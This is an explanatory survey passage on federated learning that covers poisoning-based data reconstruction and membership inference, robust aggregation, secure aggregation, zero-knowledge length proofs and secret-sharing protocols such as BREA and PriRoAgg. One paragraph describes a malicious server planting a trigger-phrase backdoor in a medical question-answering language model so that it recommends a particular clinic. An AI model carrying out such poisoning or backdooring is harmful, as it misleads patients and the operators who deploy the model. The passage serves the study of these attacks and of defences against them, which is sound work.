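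The theorem gives an upper bound on the error. The bound is lower when training has made less progress, and Yue and colleagues take this as support for their claim that less trained models leak more. But the bound could rise from 0.2 to 0.6 during training while the true error stayed at 0.1. The theorem shows that an attacker who does well in the first round will still do fairly well while the model has changed little, but not that the error rises later or that slowing the training lowers it.

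The theorem also leaves out the features that matter most in the experiments. It assumes plain averaging rather than a robust rule, and its proof assumes that the loss falls in every round, which a successful poisoning attack may prevent. If the loss rose above its starting value, the expression under the square root would be negative.

Finally, the proof requires that a small change in the update causes only a limited change in the reconstructed image. Recovering a record by dividing one gradient by another violates this condition when the denominator is close to zero. The experiments used five local steps, and Yue and colleagues leave a full analysis of that case to future work.

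### Larger images and several attackers

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients*, tested client-side reconstruction on larger colour images and deeper networks. Their attacker controls about 20% of the clients and makes the shared model perform badly on one class of images, so that an honest client's gradient for an image of that class dominates the combined update. Inverting that update then yields mostly that image.

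With ten clients and no robust aggregation rule, older attacks that clients can run without poisoning produced images with a PSNR between 4.4 and 7.0, which are just noise. The poisoning attack reached 10.2 to 17.5. On Fan and colleagues' scale, the images are mostly unrecognisable at the low end of that range and mostly recognisable at the high end.

Robust rules made little difference to how close the copies were. The average LPIPS, where lower means a closer copy, was 0.377 with no robust rule, 0.358 with Multi-Krum and 0.350 with Bulyan, a related rule that also filters updates by distance. It was 0.387 with a rule that checks updates on a validation set, and 0.462 with AFA, a weighted average. Du and colleagues would call all these images unrecognisable, although volunteers recognised some of FedLeak's images at a similar score.

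Multi-Krum even helped the poisoning. Wei and colleagues found that in eight of nine settings, the shared model came closer to the one the attackers wanted with Multi-Krum than with plain averaging. This is probably because Multi-Krum accepted the attackers' disguised updates and discarded some honest ones, which gave the attackers more weight.

The attacker cannot choose a particular person's image and has to wait until some honest client trains on the chosen class. In the main tests, only one image of that class contributes to a round. When several do, similar images blend together. Reconstruction also worsened as clients' data became less alike, with PSNR falling from 14.5 to 9.9 in one series.

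Wei and colleagues say the attack leaves overall accuracy intact, but accuracy fell in their own experiments when the attacker knew less about the other clients' data. On CIFAR-100 with Multi-Krum, accuracy was 69.8% without an attack, 61.2% when the attacker had partial knowledge of that data, and 64.6% when the attacker had none. A server that tracked accuracy might notice such a drop. The attackers also need to control enough of the clients, and the lowest share at which poisoning succeeded was 7.5%.

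### Finding out whether one record took part

Poisoning also helps with membership inference, which needs much less information than reconstruction. The attacker pushes the model to misclassify a chosen record. If an honest client holds that record, its training keeps correcting the mistake, so a correct classification suggests that the record is in someone's data. AgrEvader, a 2023 attack, hid such updates from robust aggregation rules by blending them with ordinary ones.

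*Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger version of the attack. It keeps the malicious update less unusual than the most unusual honest one, so a robust rule may discard an honest client's update instead. In the main tests, one of ten clients was malicious and had to decide whether each of 300 records belonged to the other clients. The table shows the percentage the malicious client got right when clients held similar data.

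| Data | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | Angular Trimmed-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital discharge records | 89.7 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 80.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3 | 75.3 | 85.7 | 71.3 |
| STL10 (photographs) | 90.0 | 86.3 | 83.3 | 82.7 |
| FER2013 (facial expressions) | 93.3 | 81.6 | 93.6 | 78.6 |

The median protected CIFAR-10 fairly well but did not protect the hospital records, the most sensitive of the four datasets. Multi-Krum did not protect them either, with 89.0%. On the same records, AgrEvader did better against Multi-Krum (83.6%) than against plain averaging (80.4%).

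These figures overstate the threat in two ways. They come from the attacker's best round, which a real attacker could not identify without knowing the answers. They also come from an attacker who sees the honest clients' updates, which is already a breach of privacy. Without that access, and with ten attackers among 50 clients, the attack still got 84.3% of the hospital records right under plain averaging, 82.9% under the median and 82.3% under the trimmed mean.

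Mo and colleagues propose a defence called Angular Trimmed-mean, which computes the angle between every two updates, drops the updates with the largest average angles and averages the rest. It lowered the attack's success in all four rows, but the attacker was still right at least 71% of the time. In a separate experiment on the hospital records, the attack reached 88.0% against this defence and 88.4% against plain averaging, so the benefit may not be stable. The accompanying theorem limits how far the average angle can drift from its expected value, but it does not limit what an attacker can infer.

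The median and the trimmed mean made membership inference less successful for an attacker that only listened, by one to six points on every dataset in the table. Yue and colleagues found the opposite for reconstruction, which robust rules made easier for a listener. The two attacks probably respond differently to slow training. Membership inference relies on the model fitting its training records better than other records, which happens mostly late in training, while reconstruction works best early. A rule that slows training could therefore make membership inference harder and reconstruction easier.

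### When removing the poison reduces the leak

If an attack relies on poisoned updates to learn about other clients' data, an aggregation rule that excludes those updates should reduce the leak, as the median did against sign flipping. *Robust Federated Learning Mitigates Client-side Training Data Distribution Inference Attacks* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a rule called InferGuard for this purpose. The server computes the coordinate-wise median of the updates, rejects any update that lies too far from it relative to the median's length, and averages the rest.

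In an attack that Hitaj and colleagues introduced in 2017, a malicious client trains a generative network to produce images of a class it does not hold, and sends manipulated updates to draw out more information about that class. The generated images usually resemble the class in general rather than a particular record, but they can expose a person when the class contains only that person's pictures, as in the AT&T collection of faces.

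One of ten clients was malicious. The table shows how similar its images were to real ones, measured by SSIM, where 1 means identical.

| Data | Plain average | Multi-Krum | Median | InferGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| AT&T faces | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| House numbers | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Traffic signs | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

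InferGuard gave the lowest similarity of the four rules on every dataset, while Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging on three of them. On MNIST, Multi-Krum accepted the malicious update in almost every round, and InferGuard rejected it in every round after the attack began. InferGuard also lowered the success of a membership inference attack from 70% to 61%, and the model's accuracy rose from 65% to 70%.

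InferGuard's advantage is less clear on the other image measures. PSNR barely differed between the rules on most datasets, and on the faces LPIPS was slightly worse with InferGuard than with plain averaging. Xu and colleagues treat SSIM as the main measure. They also chose a different rejection threshold for each dataset, which a server could not easily do without knowing what the attack looks like.

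An attacker who adapts can undo most of InferGuard's protection. When the malicious client kept its weights close to the shared model's, similarity on MNIST rose from 0.22 to 0.48, compared with 0.50 for plain averaging. Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all protected data less well than plain averaging in this test, with similarity between 0.57 and 0.62.

InferGuard also acts only on the updates an attacker sends. A client whose update the server rejects still receives the next model and can keep trying to learn about other clients' data from it.

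## Hiding updates from the server while limiting bad ones

A trustworthy server that publishes only the new model still reads every update before combining them. Secure aggregation removes the need for that trust, because the server learns only the sum of the updates. Bonawitz and colleagues introduced it to federated learning in 2017, using random masks that cancel when the server adds the updates.

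### Masks that cancel

Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so it cancels out in the total.

The five clients from the earlier example sent 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −20 for one weight. They form ten pairs, and each pair agrees on a random number. The clients count in tenths so that every value is a whole number, and they keep only the remainder after dividing by 1,000. Suppose clients 1 and 2 agree on 412. Client 1 adds 412 to its value and client 2 subtracts it from its own. The other nine pairs do the same with their numbers.

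| Client | Update | In tenths | Total of its masks | Value it sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 1,384 | 393 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 10 | 923 | 933 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 11 | 305 | 316 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 13 | −1,339 | 674 |
| 5 | −20 | −200 | −1,273 | 527 |

The values sent add up to 2,843, which leaves a remainder of 843. Remainders above 500 stand for negative numbers, so 843 means −157 tenths, or −15.7. This is exactly the sum of the five updates.

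The server cannot tell that client 5 sent the −20. The masks make every value from 0 to 999 equally likely for each client, so 527 is no more suspicious than 393. The same five masked values would fit any five updates that add up to −15.7. This protection weakens only if some clients collude with the server, which can then subtract their updates from the sum.

Real protocols use a much larger divisor. *DisAgg* (2026), a protocol of this type, notes that rounding updates to whole units barely affects the model if the divisor is at least $2^{32}$. Each pair of clients also agrees on one short seed instead of a separate number for every weight, and both expand it into a mask as long as the update.

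Phones often drop out partway through a round. Avent and colleagues expect at least 5% of participating devices to fail or drop out. If client 3 vanished after the others had applied their masks, the remaining four values would give −47.3 instead of the correct −16.8. Each client therefore splits its secret into shares and gives them to the other clients beforehand. If a client drops out, enough of the others can help the server rebuild and remove that client's masks.

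A server could then pretend that a client had dropped out, collect the shares and unmask an update that had arrived. To prevent this, each client also adds a mask of its own. The other clients help remove either a client's pairwise masks or its own mask, but never both.

### Why a robust rule cannot work from the sum

In the example, the server learns that the average is −3.14, but it cannot compute the median from the average. The five updates have a median of 1.0, but if all five clients had sent −3.14, the average would be the same and the median would be −3.14.

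No robust rule can depend only on the sum of the updates. Suppose a rule's output depends only on the sum $s$ of $n$ updates. If all $n$ clients send $s/n$, the definition of $(f,\kappa)$-robustness requires the output $s/n$, because the honest clients' updates are identical. The rule must then return $s/n$ for every other set of updates with the same sum, so it is the plain average, which is not robust for any $\kappa$.

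Secure aggregation reveals one linear function of the updates, while robust rules depend on comparisons. The median and the trimmed mean sort the clients' values, and Krum compares distances between pairs of updates. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo, 2021) calls this a fundamental tension, since cryptographic protocols handle sums more efficiently than comparisons. Some protocols still evaluate a full robust rule on hidden updates. One example is *PVBRF-ID* (2026), which relies on two servers that must not collude.

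The server could discard a whole round when the average looks implausible, but one Byzantine client could then stop training by spoiling every round.

### What the sum still reveals

Wilson's attack, described earlier as one a client can run, needs only the sum of the updates, so a curious server can run it too. The attack weakens as more clients take part, so secure aggregation protects a client best when many others take part in the same round.

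Secure aggregation also does not limit what the combined result reveals about a person. In *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), several institutions combine summaries of their donors' immune cells to find shared patterns of gene activity. Secure aggregation hides each institution's summary from the coordinator, but the combined patterns tend to fit the donors whose data was used better than other people. An attacker who holds a person's data can therefore use the fit to guess whether that person took part.

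Sums from several rounds can reveal more than the sum from one round. Suppose all five clients take part in one round, and all except client 1 take part in the next. If their updates barely change, the sums are −15.7 and −16.6, and the difference is client 1's update, 0.9. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a server that follows the protocol and exploits this over many rounds. The server separates a few linear features of the updates instead of whole updates, which made its membership inference more accurate.

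Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) also warn about this leak in *Armadillo* and point to controlling which clients take part together as a remedy. For example, if clients always take part in fixed blocks, the difference between two sums never isolates a single client.

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that a malicious server can extract one client's update from a single round by sending different models to different clients. The target gets the normal model, while the others get one in which a layer of ReLU neurons outputs zero for every record. Their gradients for that layer are zero, so the sum for that layer is the target's own gradient. The attack works with any number of clients, and even perfect cryptography would not prevent it, because the protocol still computes the sum correctly.

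Clients can defend themselves by checking that they all received the same model. In one approach, clients derive their pairwise masks partly from a fingerprint of the model, so the masks cancel only between clients with identical models. In Armadillo, a committee of clients compares the fingerprints and excludes any client whose fingerprint differs from the majority's.

This check does not catch a server that sends everyone the same manipulated model. *Robbing the Fed*, for example, adds a layer that separates records regardless of which clients they come from. Secure aggregation gives the server more records to separate and hides whose they are, but the server can still read any record it isolates. To detect such an attack, clients would have to inspect the model itself. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical test of the weights that each client runs before training, and argues that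 such tests make malicious-server attacks far less threatening than earlier work suggested.

*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes another defence, in which the server can read an entry of the sum only if at least $t$ clients contributed a non-zero value to it. This would block the attack above, because only the target contributes to the chosen layer. A server could still get around it by making the other clients' gradients very small instead of zero.

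The protocol must also show the server which entries of each client's update are non-zero. In the text model that McMahan and colleagues described, the positions of those entries identify the words a user typed, so the defence is a poor fit unless something else hides the positions.

A server can also use leaked data to damage the model. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that reconstructs text from the updates of clients fine-tuning a medical question-answering model. The server then uses that text to train the model to recommend a particular clinic when a trigger phrase appears. In a preliminary test with four clients, a backdoor built from the clients' own data worked 95% of the time and left ordinary answers almost unchanged, while one built from a public medical dataset worked 32% of the time and made ordinary answers worse. Secure aggregation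 would make the reconstruction harder by hiding individual updates, and so protect the model as well as the data.

### Hiding clients in small groups

A compromise is to use secure aggregation within small groups and a robust rule across them. Velicheti and colleagues call their version SHARE. In each round, the server randomly assigns clients to groups of equal size. Clients add masks to their updates that cancel within each group, so the server learns only the group's average. It then applies Krum, the trimmed mean or another robust rule to the group averages, as if they were individual updates.

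A single Byzantine client can spoil its whole group's average, so smaller groups tolerate more attackers but hide each client less well. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are Byzantine. In the worst case, each is in a different group, so ten groups are spoiled. A robust rule needs a majority of clean groups, so there must be more than 20 groups, which means fewer than five clients in each. With groups of four, there are 25 groups, at least 15 of them clean, and each client's update is hidden among four instead of 100.

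In general, the group size must be less than $n/(2f)$. This limit depends only on the share of Byzantine clients, so recruiting more clients does not by itself allow larger groups. If 1% of clients are Byzantine, groups can have up to 49 members. If 20% are, the limit is two, and at 25% even pairs are too large.

Even when clients are randomly assigned to groups of five, the ten Byzantine clients land in ten different groups in about one round in ten. Half of the 20 group averages are then bad, and no aggregation rule can guarantee a limit on the damage. An attacker who sends enormous values could ruin the model in one such round.

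Grouping also reduces accuracy. In the worst case with groups of four, the ten spoiled groups contain 30 honest clients, a third of the honest total, and their updates are lost or distorted. The smallest possible $\kappa$ rises from $10/80 = 0.125$ for 100 separate updates to $10/5 = 2$ for 25 group averages with ten bad ones. Averaging four random clients divides the spread by about four, so the smallest squared error that any rule can guarantee is about $2/4 = 0.5$ of the original spread, four times as much as without groups. With only one Byzantine client, the same calculation gives about 0.010 without groups and 0.011 with them.

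When attackers are rare, averaging updates before applying the robust rule can help. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) average random "buckets" of updates, mainly because this improves the proven error for models with many weights. They add that secure aggregation can compute the bucket averages, which also protects clients from a curious server. They assume that the server cannot pose as a client or recruit any. Otherwise, a server that controlled three clients in a bucket of four could compute the fourth client's update exactly.

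Velicheti and colleagues tested SHARE on CIFAR-10 with 60 clients, 12 of which trained on wrong labels. All clients held similar data. With groups of three, training succeeded under the trimmed mean and Krum, but accuracy fell as the groups grew, and training eventually began to diverge. A third rule, Zeno++, matched the accuracy reached without an attack at every group size they tried, but it needs validation data on the server.

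The success with groups of three cannot be guaranteed in the worst case, where the 12 attackers corrupt 12 of the 20 groups, a majority. Velicheti and colleagues explain the result by assuming that their trimmed mean, which discards two thirds of its inputs, tolerates 40 bad updates out of 60. No such rule can tolerate more than half, as their own survey of earlier work acknowledges. The experiment probably shows typical behaviour against a weak attacker, since about half of randomly chosen groups of three would contain no attackers and wrong labels are a mild attack.

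To recover some of the honest updates lost in spoiled groups, SHARE can regroup the same updates several times within a round and average the results, but this quickly weakens privacy. Suppose honest clients 1, 2 and 3 hold 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and regrouping lets the server see the sum of each pair. Clients 1 and 2 give 1.9, clients 1 and 3 give 2.0, and clients 2 and 3 give 2.1. The server can add the first two sums, subtract the third and halve the result to get client 1's update, 0.9. Velicheti and colleagues show that the probability of such a recovery approaches 1 as the number of regroupings increases. They often got good results with only one grouping per round. Regrouping between rounds carries a similar risk if updates change slowly.

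Even if clients are grouped only once, combining updates in groups of four gives weak protection against a determined attacker. The client-side attacks described earlier reconstructed images from the combined update of four clients, although each client contributed little data. A group of four hospitals with thousands of patients each would be harder to attack.

*CQSA* (Nath and Kasyap, 2026) uses groups of four or five for a different reason. Clients encode their updates in entangled quantum particles, and measuring the particles gives the server only each group's sum. Entanglement becomes less reliable as more particles share it, so small groups suit current hardware, which the paper simulates. The server then compares the group sums using an ordinary robust rule. In the worst case, this works only if fewer than 10% of clients are Byzantine for groups of five, or fewer than 12.5% for groups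 of four, however good the quantum hardware is.

### Proving that an update is short

Clients can also stay hidden in one large group if each gives the server a zero-knowledge proof that its update is not too long. Such a proof convinces the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The server adds up only the updates with valid proofs.

One technique, which Ma and colleagues use in Armadillo, relies on the theorem that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. Suppose an update's length may be at most 2, which is 20 when measured in tenths. Client 4 holds 13 and must show that $13^2$ is at most $20^2$. The difference is $400-169=231$, which equals $15^2+2^2+1^2+1^2$. The client proves that it knows four such numbers without revealing them or its update. Client 5 holds −200, and $400-40{,}000$ is negative, so it cannot be the sum of four squares. For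 an update with many weights, the sum of the squared entries replaces $13^2$.

The proof needs two additions to be secure.

- Cryptographic arithmetic keeps only remainders, which can hide an enormous number. With a divisor of 1,000, $200^2+20^2=40{,}400$ leaves the same remainder as 400, so client 5 could pass the test with the numbers 20, 0, 0 and 0. Clients therefore also prove that all the numbers are too small to wrap around.
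- A client could prove a statement about one update and submit another. It therefore commits to its update cryptographically and proves that the hidden update it sent is the same one.

Ma and colleagues compare several systems of this kind. In the table, $n$ is the number of clients and $d$ the number of weights.

| System | Rounds of messages per sum | If a client cheats | Each client's computation grows as |
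|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 4 | Removes it and finishes | $d\,n^2$ |
| RoFL | 6 | Stops | $d\log n$ |
| ACORN-detect | 7 | Stops | $d\log n$ |
| ACORN-robust | $6+\log n$ | Removes it and finishes | $d\log n+\log^2 n$ |
| Armadillo | 3 | Removes it and finishes | $d$ + committee size |

EIFFeL can check updates against any validity rule, while the other four limit an update's length and largest entry. EIFFeL's entry in the third column is uncertain, because another passage of the paper says that EIFFeL does not guarantee a correct sum when clients cheat.

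Armadillo needs only three rounds because most clients send everything in the first. In that round, each client encrypts its update with a fresh key, attaches the proofs and splits the key into shares for a committee of clients. In the second round, committee members check their shares and report any that are wrong, with evidence the server can verify. In the third, each member adds up its shares for the accepted clients and sends the total to the server. The server reconstructs the sum of the keys, which lets it decrypt the sum of the updates but not any individual update. With error correction, it can still recover the right sum if a few dishonest committee members send false totals.

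Fewer rounds save time because the server has to wait for slow phones in each round. A protocol that tolerates 10% of clients dropping out in total can lose about 3% per round over three rounds, but only about 1% per round over nine, so the server must wait longer in each of the nine. Ma and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients, of which 1%, 5% or 10% were dishonest. ACORN-robust needed 9, 11 and 13 rounds respectively, and at least 203 to 341 seconds in total. Armadillo always needed three rounds and took 37 to 55 seconds.

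Armadillo's clients do about 1.6 times as much computation as ACORN-robust's. The comparison relies on estimates for ACORN-robust, which its designers never implemented. It also favours ACORN-robust by leaving out its server's computation time.

In tests on one core of a recent Apple processor, a client needed about 1.1 seconds of computation for an update of roughly 1,000 weights and 15 seconds for roughly 16,000. McMahan and colleagues' image classifier has 1,663,370 weights, about a hundred times as many. If computation and communication kept growing in proportion to the number of weights, each client would compute for about 25 minutes and send more than 50 megabytes per round. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models and put very large ones out of scope.

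Armadillo's privacy guarantee covers an honest-but-curious server that colludes with some clients, but not a malicious server. For example, a malicious server could pair an honest client's encrypted share with the wrong commitment. The committee member would then report the share as invalid and reveal it in the evidence. According to Ma and colleagues, RoFL and ACORN-detect claim to protect clients from a malicious server but give no formal proof of this once the length checks are included.

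### How much damage a length limit allows

In the five-client example, a limit of 2 stops client 5 from sending −20, but it can still send −2. The sum is then 2.3 and the average 0.46, compared with −3.14 without the limit and 1.075 for the four honest clients. The weight moves in the right direction, but less than half as far as it should.

Tightening the limit helps little. With a limit of 1.3, the largest honest value, the average rises to 0.6. With a limit of 1, the clients with updates of 1.1 and 1.3 must shorten them, and the average falls to 0.58. In general, if honest updates also stay within the limit $C$, then $f$ Byzantine clients can move the average by at most $2fC/n$.

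Even with the length limit, the average does not meet the $(f,\kappa)$ guarantee for a robust rule. If all four honest clients sent 1, a robust rule would have to return 1, but the average is 0.4 when client 5 sends −2. The error persists when honest updates shrink, as they usually do towards the end of training. If client 5 keeps sending −2, the average reaches zero when the honest updates average 0.5, so the weight stops moving before it reaches its best value. Lowering the limit during training would reduce this error, but the server has to choose each new limit without seeing the individual updates.

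Ma and colleagues still defend length limits as a practical first line of defence, though they acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks get past them. They cite experiments with RoFL in which limits on an update's length and largest entry stopped many severe attacks. They also cite a backdoor study in which a limit at the 90th percentile of honest lengths almost neutralised attackers who enlarged their updates.

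A length limit would probably have missed the aircraft-engine backdoor described earlier, because the malicious airline's update was of ordinary length.

Plain averaging with a limit on update length can also be safer than a robust rule when the attacker's updates stay within the spread of honest ones. In Malkani's test of the "A Little Is Enough" attack on heart data, the worst-served hospital lost far less accuracy under the plain average than under the median. A length limit would barely change the plain average there, because the attacker's updates were already of ordinary size.

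### Two meanings of "robust"

Papers on secure aggregation often call a protocol robust if the server always gets a correct sum, even when clients drop out or break the rules. Ma and colleagues' definition requires the result to equal the sum of the honest clients' updates and some set of permitted values from the dishonest ones. If any value is permitted, −15.7 is a correct result in the five-client example, and a protocol that returns it is robust.

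Disruption resistance is a separate term for the stronger guarantee that dishonest clients can contribute only values from a restricted set. With a limit of 2, every sum from 2.3 to 6.3 then counts as correct, so the average can be anything from 0.46 to 1.26. A robust aggregation rule instead aims to keep the result near the honest average even when the Byzantine clients' values look valid.

*Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) distinguishes a forgery, which is a result that differs from the true sum of all clients' inputs, from a compromise, which is a result far from the sum of the honest clients' inputs. In the example, −15.7 is a compromise but not a forgery, since it is the true sum of what the clients sent. A protocol that lets clients verify the sum would detect a forgery but accept −15.7.

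"Byzantine" is ambiguous in the same way. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (Del Pozzo, Desreumaux and colleagues, 2026) lists four uses of the word. It can describe participants who try to recover private updates, corrupt the computation of the sum, poison the model with well-formed updates, or do anything at all, including halting. The paper's protocol is robust to "fully Byzantine" behaviour by the servers that add up the updates, but it assumes that clients are only honest-but-curious, so a client that sends −20 falls outside its threat model.

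## Computing a robust rule on hidden updates

Secure aggregation lets the server compute only a sum, and no robust rule can work from a sum alone. Secure multi-party computation, known since the 1980s, lets a group compute any function of its members' private inputs, including a median or Krum, while the members learn only the result. In practice, however, the participants have to exchange far more data than secure aggregation requires, and clients have to trust that not too many of those doing the computation will collude.

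### Why additions are cheap and comparisons expensive

Many of these protocols use secret sharing, in which a client splits a number into pieces that are useless on their own. In the five-client example, client 1 holds 0.9, or 9 in tenths. It picks a random slope, say 4, and sends client $j$ the value $9+4j$. The five shares are 13, 17, 21, 25 and 29. Any two clients can extend the line back to zero and recover the secret. Clients 1 and 2, for example, compute $2\times13-17=9$. A single share reveals nothing, because every possible secret has a line that passes through that share. As with masks, real protocols keep only remainders. To withstand $t$ colluding clients, the sender replaces the line with a curve that has $t$ random coefficients, so recovering the secret takes $t+1$ shares.

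Clients can add two hidden numbers without communicating. Client 2 holds 10 and picks the slope 7, so its shares are 17, 24, 31, 38 and 45. Each client adds the two shares it holds, which gives 30, 41, 52, 63 and 74. These lie on a line that has the value 19 at zero, the sum of 9 and 10.

Multiplying is harder. If each client multiplies its two shares, the products 221, 408 and 651 lie on a parabola that equals $9\times10=90$ at zero, so recovering the result takes three clients instead of two. Further multiplications would raise that number again, so clients usually exchange fresh shares after each one to bring the curve back to its original degree.

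Comparing two hidden numbers takes many multiplications, because protocols typically split the numbers into binary digits and process each digit separately. They can't stop at the first digit where the numbers differ, as an ordinary computer can, because that would reveal where the difference is (*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*). Sorting 1,000 values takes at least about 8,500 comparisons, so a median that sorted the values for each of the 1,663,370 weights in McMahan and colleagues' image classifier would need more than 14 billion hidden comparisons per round.

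### BREA: Krum on secret shares

BREA, the system in Güler and Avestimehr's *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (2020), avoided most of this overhead. It was the first to combine a robust rule with hidden updates using a single server. Krum's distances need only additions and multiplications, so the clients can compute them on secret shares. The server does all the comparisons, using the revealed distances. A round has five steps.

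1. Each client rounds its update to whole numbers. It rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the rounded value correct on average.
2. Each client sends every other client a share of its update. It also publishes commitments that let the others check that all its shares come from the same curve.
3. For every pair of updates, each client computes the squared distance between the two shares it holds and sends that single number to the server.
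4. The server reconstructs the true distances and applies Multi-Krum to choose $m$ updates.
5. The server announces its choice. Each client adds up its shares of the chosen updates and sends the total, from which the server reconstructs the sum of those updates.

To compare the updates of clients 1 and 2, each of the first three clients squares the difference between its shares of the two updates. The differences are 4, 7 and 10, so the clients send 16, 49 and 100. The server then computes $3\times16-3\times49+100=1$, which is the squared distance between the two updates, 9 and 10.

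Byzantine clients can send false answers in steps 3 and 5, so the server uses an error-correcting code. Each false answer costs two additional correct ones, and each missing answer costs one. With at most $f$ Byzantine clients, $t$ colluding clients and $D$ dropouts, BREA requires

$$n \ge 2f+1+\max\{m+2,\; D+2t\}.$$

So and colleagues tested BREA on handwritten digits with 40 clients, $f=12$, $t=7$ and $m=13$. It learned about as well with the 12 attackers as plain averaging did without any. This was an easy test, because the attackers sent random vectors and the honest clients held similar data. At these settings the formula allows only one dropout, while Avent and colleagues expect at least 5% of phones to drop out, or two of 40.

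### What the distances disclose

If the server knows the distance between every pair of updates, it can reconstruct the updates up to a shift, a rotation and a reflection.

The sum from step 5 then lets the server narrow the updates to two mirror-image possibilities. In the five-client example, suppose Multi-Krum selects the four honest updates and the server learns that they average 1.075. The server can use the distances to work out how far each update lies from that average. Client 1's update is 0.175 away, so it is either 0.9 or 1.25. The distances also determine where the other updates lie relative to client 1's, so guessing correctly between those two values reveals all five.

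Real models have far more weights than there are clients, so an enormous number of rotations of the updates are possible. The server therefore cannot simply read off an update and invert it. But it can still see whose updates are unusual and whose are similar, which may reveal that two hospitals treat similar patients. It can also test a guess that a client trained on a particular record by computing the update that record would have produced and checking whether its distance from the average matches the client's.

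Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Without Privacy Compromises* that BREA's server may learn slightly more than the distances, because the curve produced when clients multiply shares is not completely random. For example, the product of two lines always factors into two lines, while many random parabolas do not. Adding random shares of zero removes this pattern. BREA's privacy guarantee also does not cover collusion between the server and any client.

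### Revealing less than the distances

ByITFL, a system by Xia and colleagues, reveals only the final aggregate to the server. It replaces Krum with the FLTrust rule, in which the server trains on a small dataset of its own and publishes the resulting update as a reference. Clients scale their updates to a standard length. Each update then gets a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between it and the reference, or zero if the cosine is negative. The aggregate is the average of the scaled updates, weighted by these scores.

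With a single weight, the cosine is 1 if the client's update and the reference have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs. If the server's own update is 1.0, the four honest clients score 1, the client that sent −20 scores 0, and the result is 1.0. If the server's data is misleading and its update is −0.5, only the attacker scores above zero and the result is −0.5, so the rule depends on the quality of the server's dataset.

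ByITFL replaces the cutoff at zero with a polynomial of degree $k$, so clients can compute it using only additions and multiplications. The server needs the sum of the weighted updates divided by the sum of the scores. The clients hide the two sums by multiplying both by the same secret random number, which cancels in the division. This privacy guarantee holds even against a server with unlimited computing power, while BREA's depends on a mathematical problem being hard to solve.

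Hou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PriRoAgg*, ask how little a system can reveal and still run a robust rule. Their answer is a definition called aggregated privacy. Let $x_i$ be client $i$'s update and $\phi$ a function chosen to suit the rule. The attacker, who controls the server and some clients, may learn

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i)$$

and nothing else. BREA fails this test because a distance involves two particular clients. Systems that check each update's length also fail, because they reveal whose update was invalid.

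One version of PriRoAgg approximates the geometric median. Each client contributes $x_i/\lVert x_i\rVert$ and $1/\lVert x_i\rVert$, and the server divides the sum of the first by the sum of the second. In the five-client example, this gives 3/3.84 = 0.78, compared with −3.14 for the plain average of all five clients and 1.075 for the average of the honest ones. But a client that sends a tiny update gets a very large weight. If client 5 sends −0.001 instead of −20, the result is 0.003 and training stalls. Setting a minimum value for $\lVert x_i\rVert$ in the formula would limit this.

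The other version targets backdoors. For each weight, the server learns the sum of the updates and how many clients' updates would increase it. If too few clients agree on a direction, the server reverses the step. The paper sets the threshold at one more than the number of malicious clients. In its experiments, the larger side would always meet that threshold because it contains at least half the clients, so the rule as printed would never reverse a step.

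Hou and colleagues tested PriRoAgg with 10 clients on Fashion-MNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10. The clients all held similar data, and 10 to 30% of them were malicious. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with PriRoAgg stayed between 78.6% and 79.5% under six poisoning attacks, compared with 79.5% when there was no attack or defence. Accuracy with Multi-Krum, the rule BREA uses, was between 12.6% and 15.4%. PriRoAgg also lowered the success rate of two backdoors on CIFAR-10 from about 62% to about 13%.

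With these settings and 40 clients, the server needs 39 shares to reconstruct a result. It could detect one false total but not identify who sent it, and two dropouts would stop the round.

Aggregated privacy restricts the form of the leaked information more than the amount. Suppose $\phi$ recorded which of 1,000 narrow intervals each entry of an update fell into. The sum of $\phi$ over the clients would then reveal every client's value for each weight to within one interval, without showing which client each value came from. This would satisfy the definition but reveal much more than a plain sum of the updates.

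Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, accept the leaked distances in return for better accuracy when clients hold different data. Their protocol applies nearest-neighbour mixing before Krum or Multi-Krum. The server uses the distances to find each client's nearest neighbours, then retrieves shares of the mixtures without revealing to the clients which updates it is combining. It learns the distances between the mixtures as well as those between the updates, so it learns more than BREA's server does. In tests with clients that flipped labels, mixing made training substantially more robust.

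The table compares the four systems for 12 Byzantine and 7 colluding clients, with no dropouts. It assumes that BREA selects 13 updates and that ByITFL uses a polynomial of degree 3 without splitting updates into parts.

| System | What the server learns besides the aggregate | Clients needed | Each client's communication grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREA | Distances between updates | 40 | $dn+n^2$ |
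| Egger and Bitar | Distances between updates and between mixtures | 39 | $dn^2$ |
| ByITFL | Nothing | 60 | $dn^3+n^4$ |
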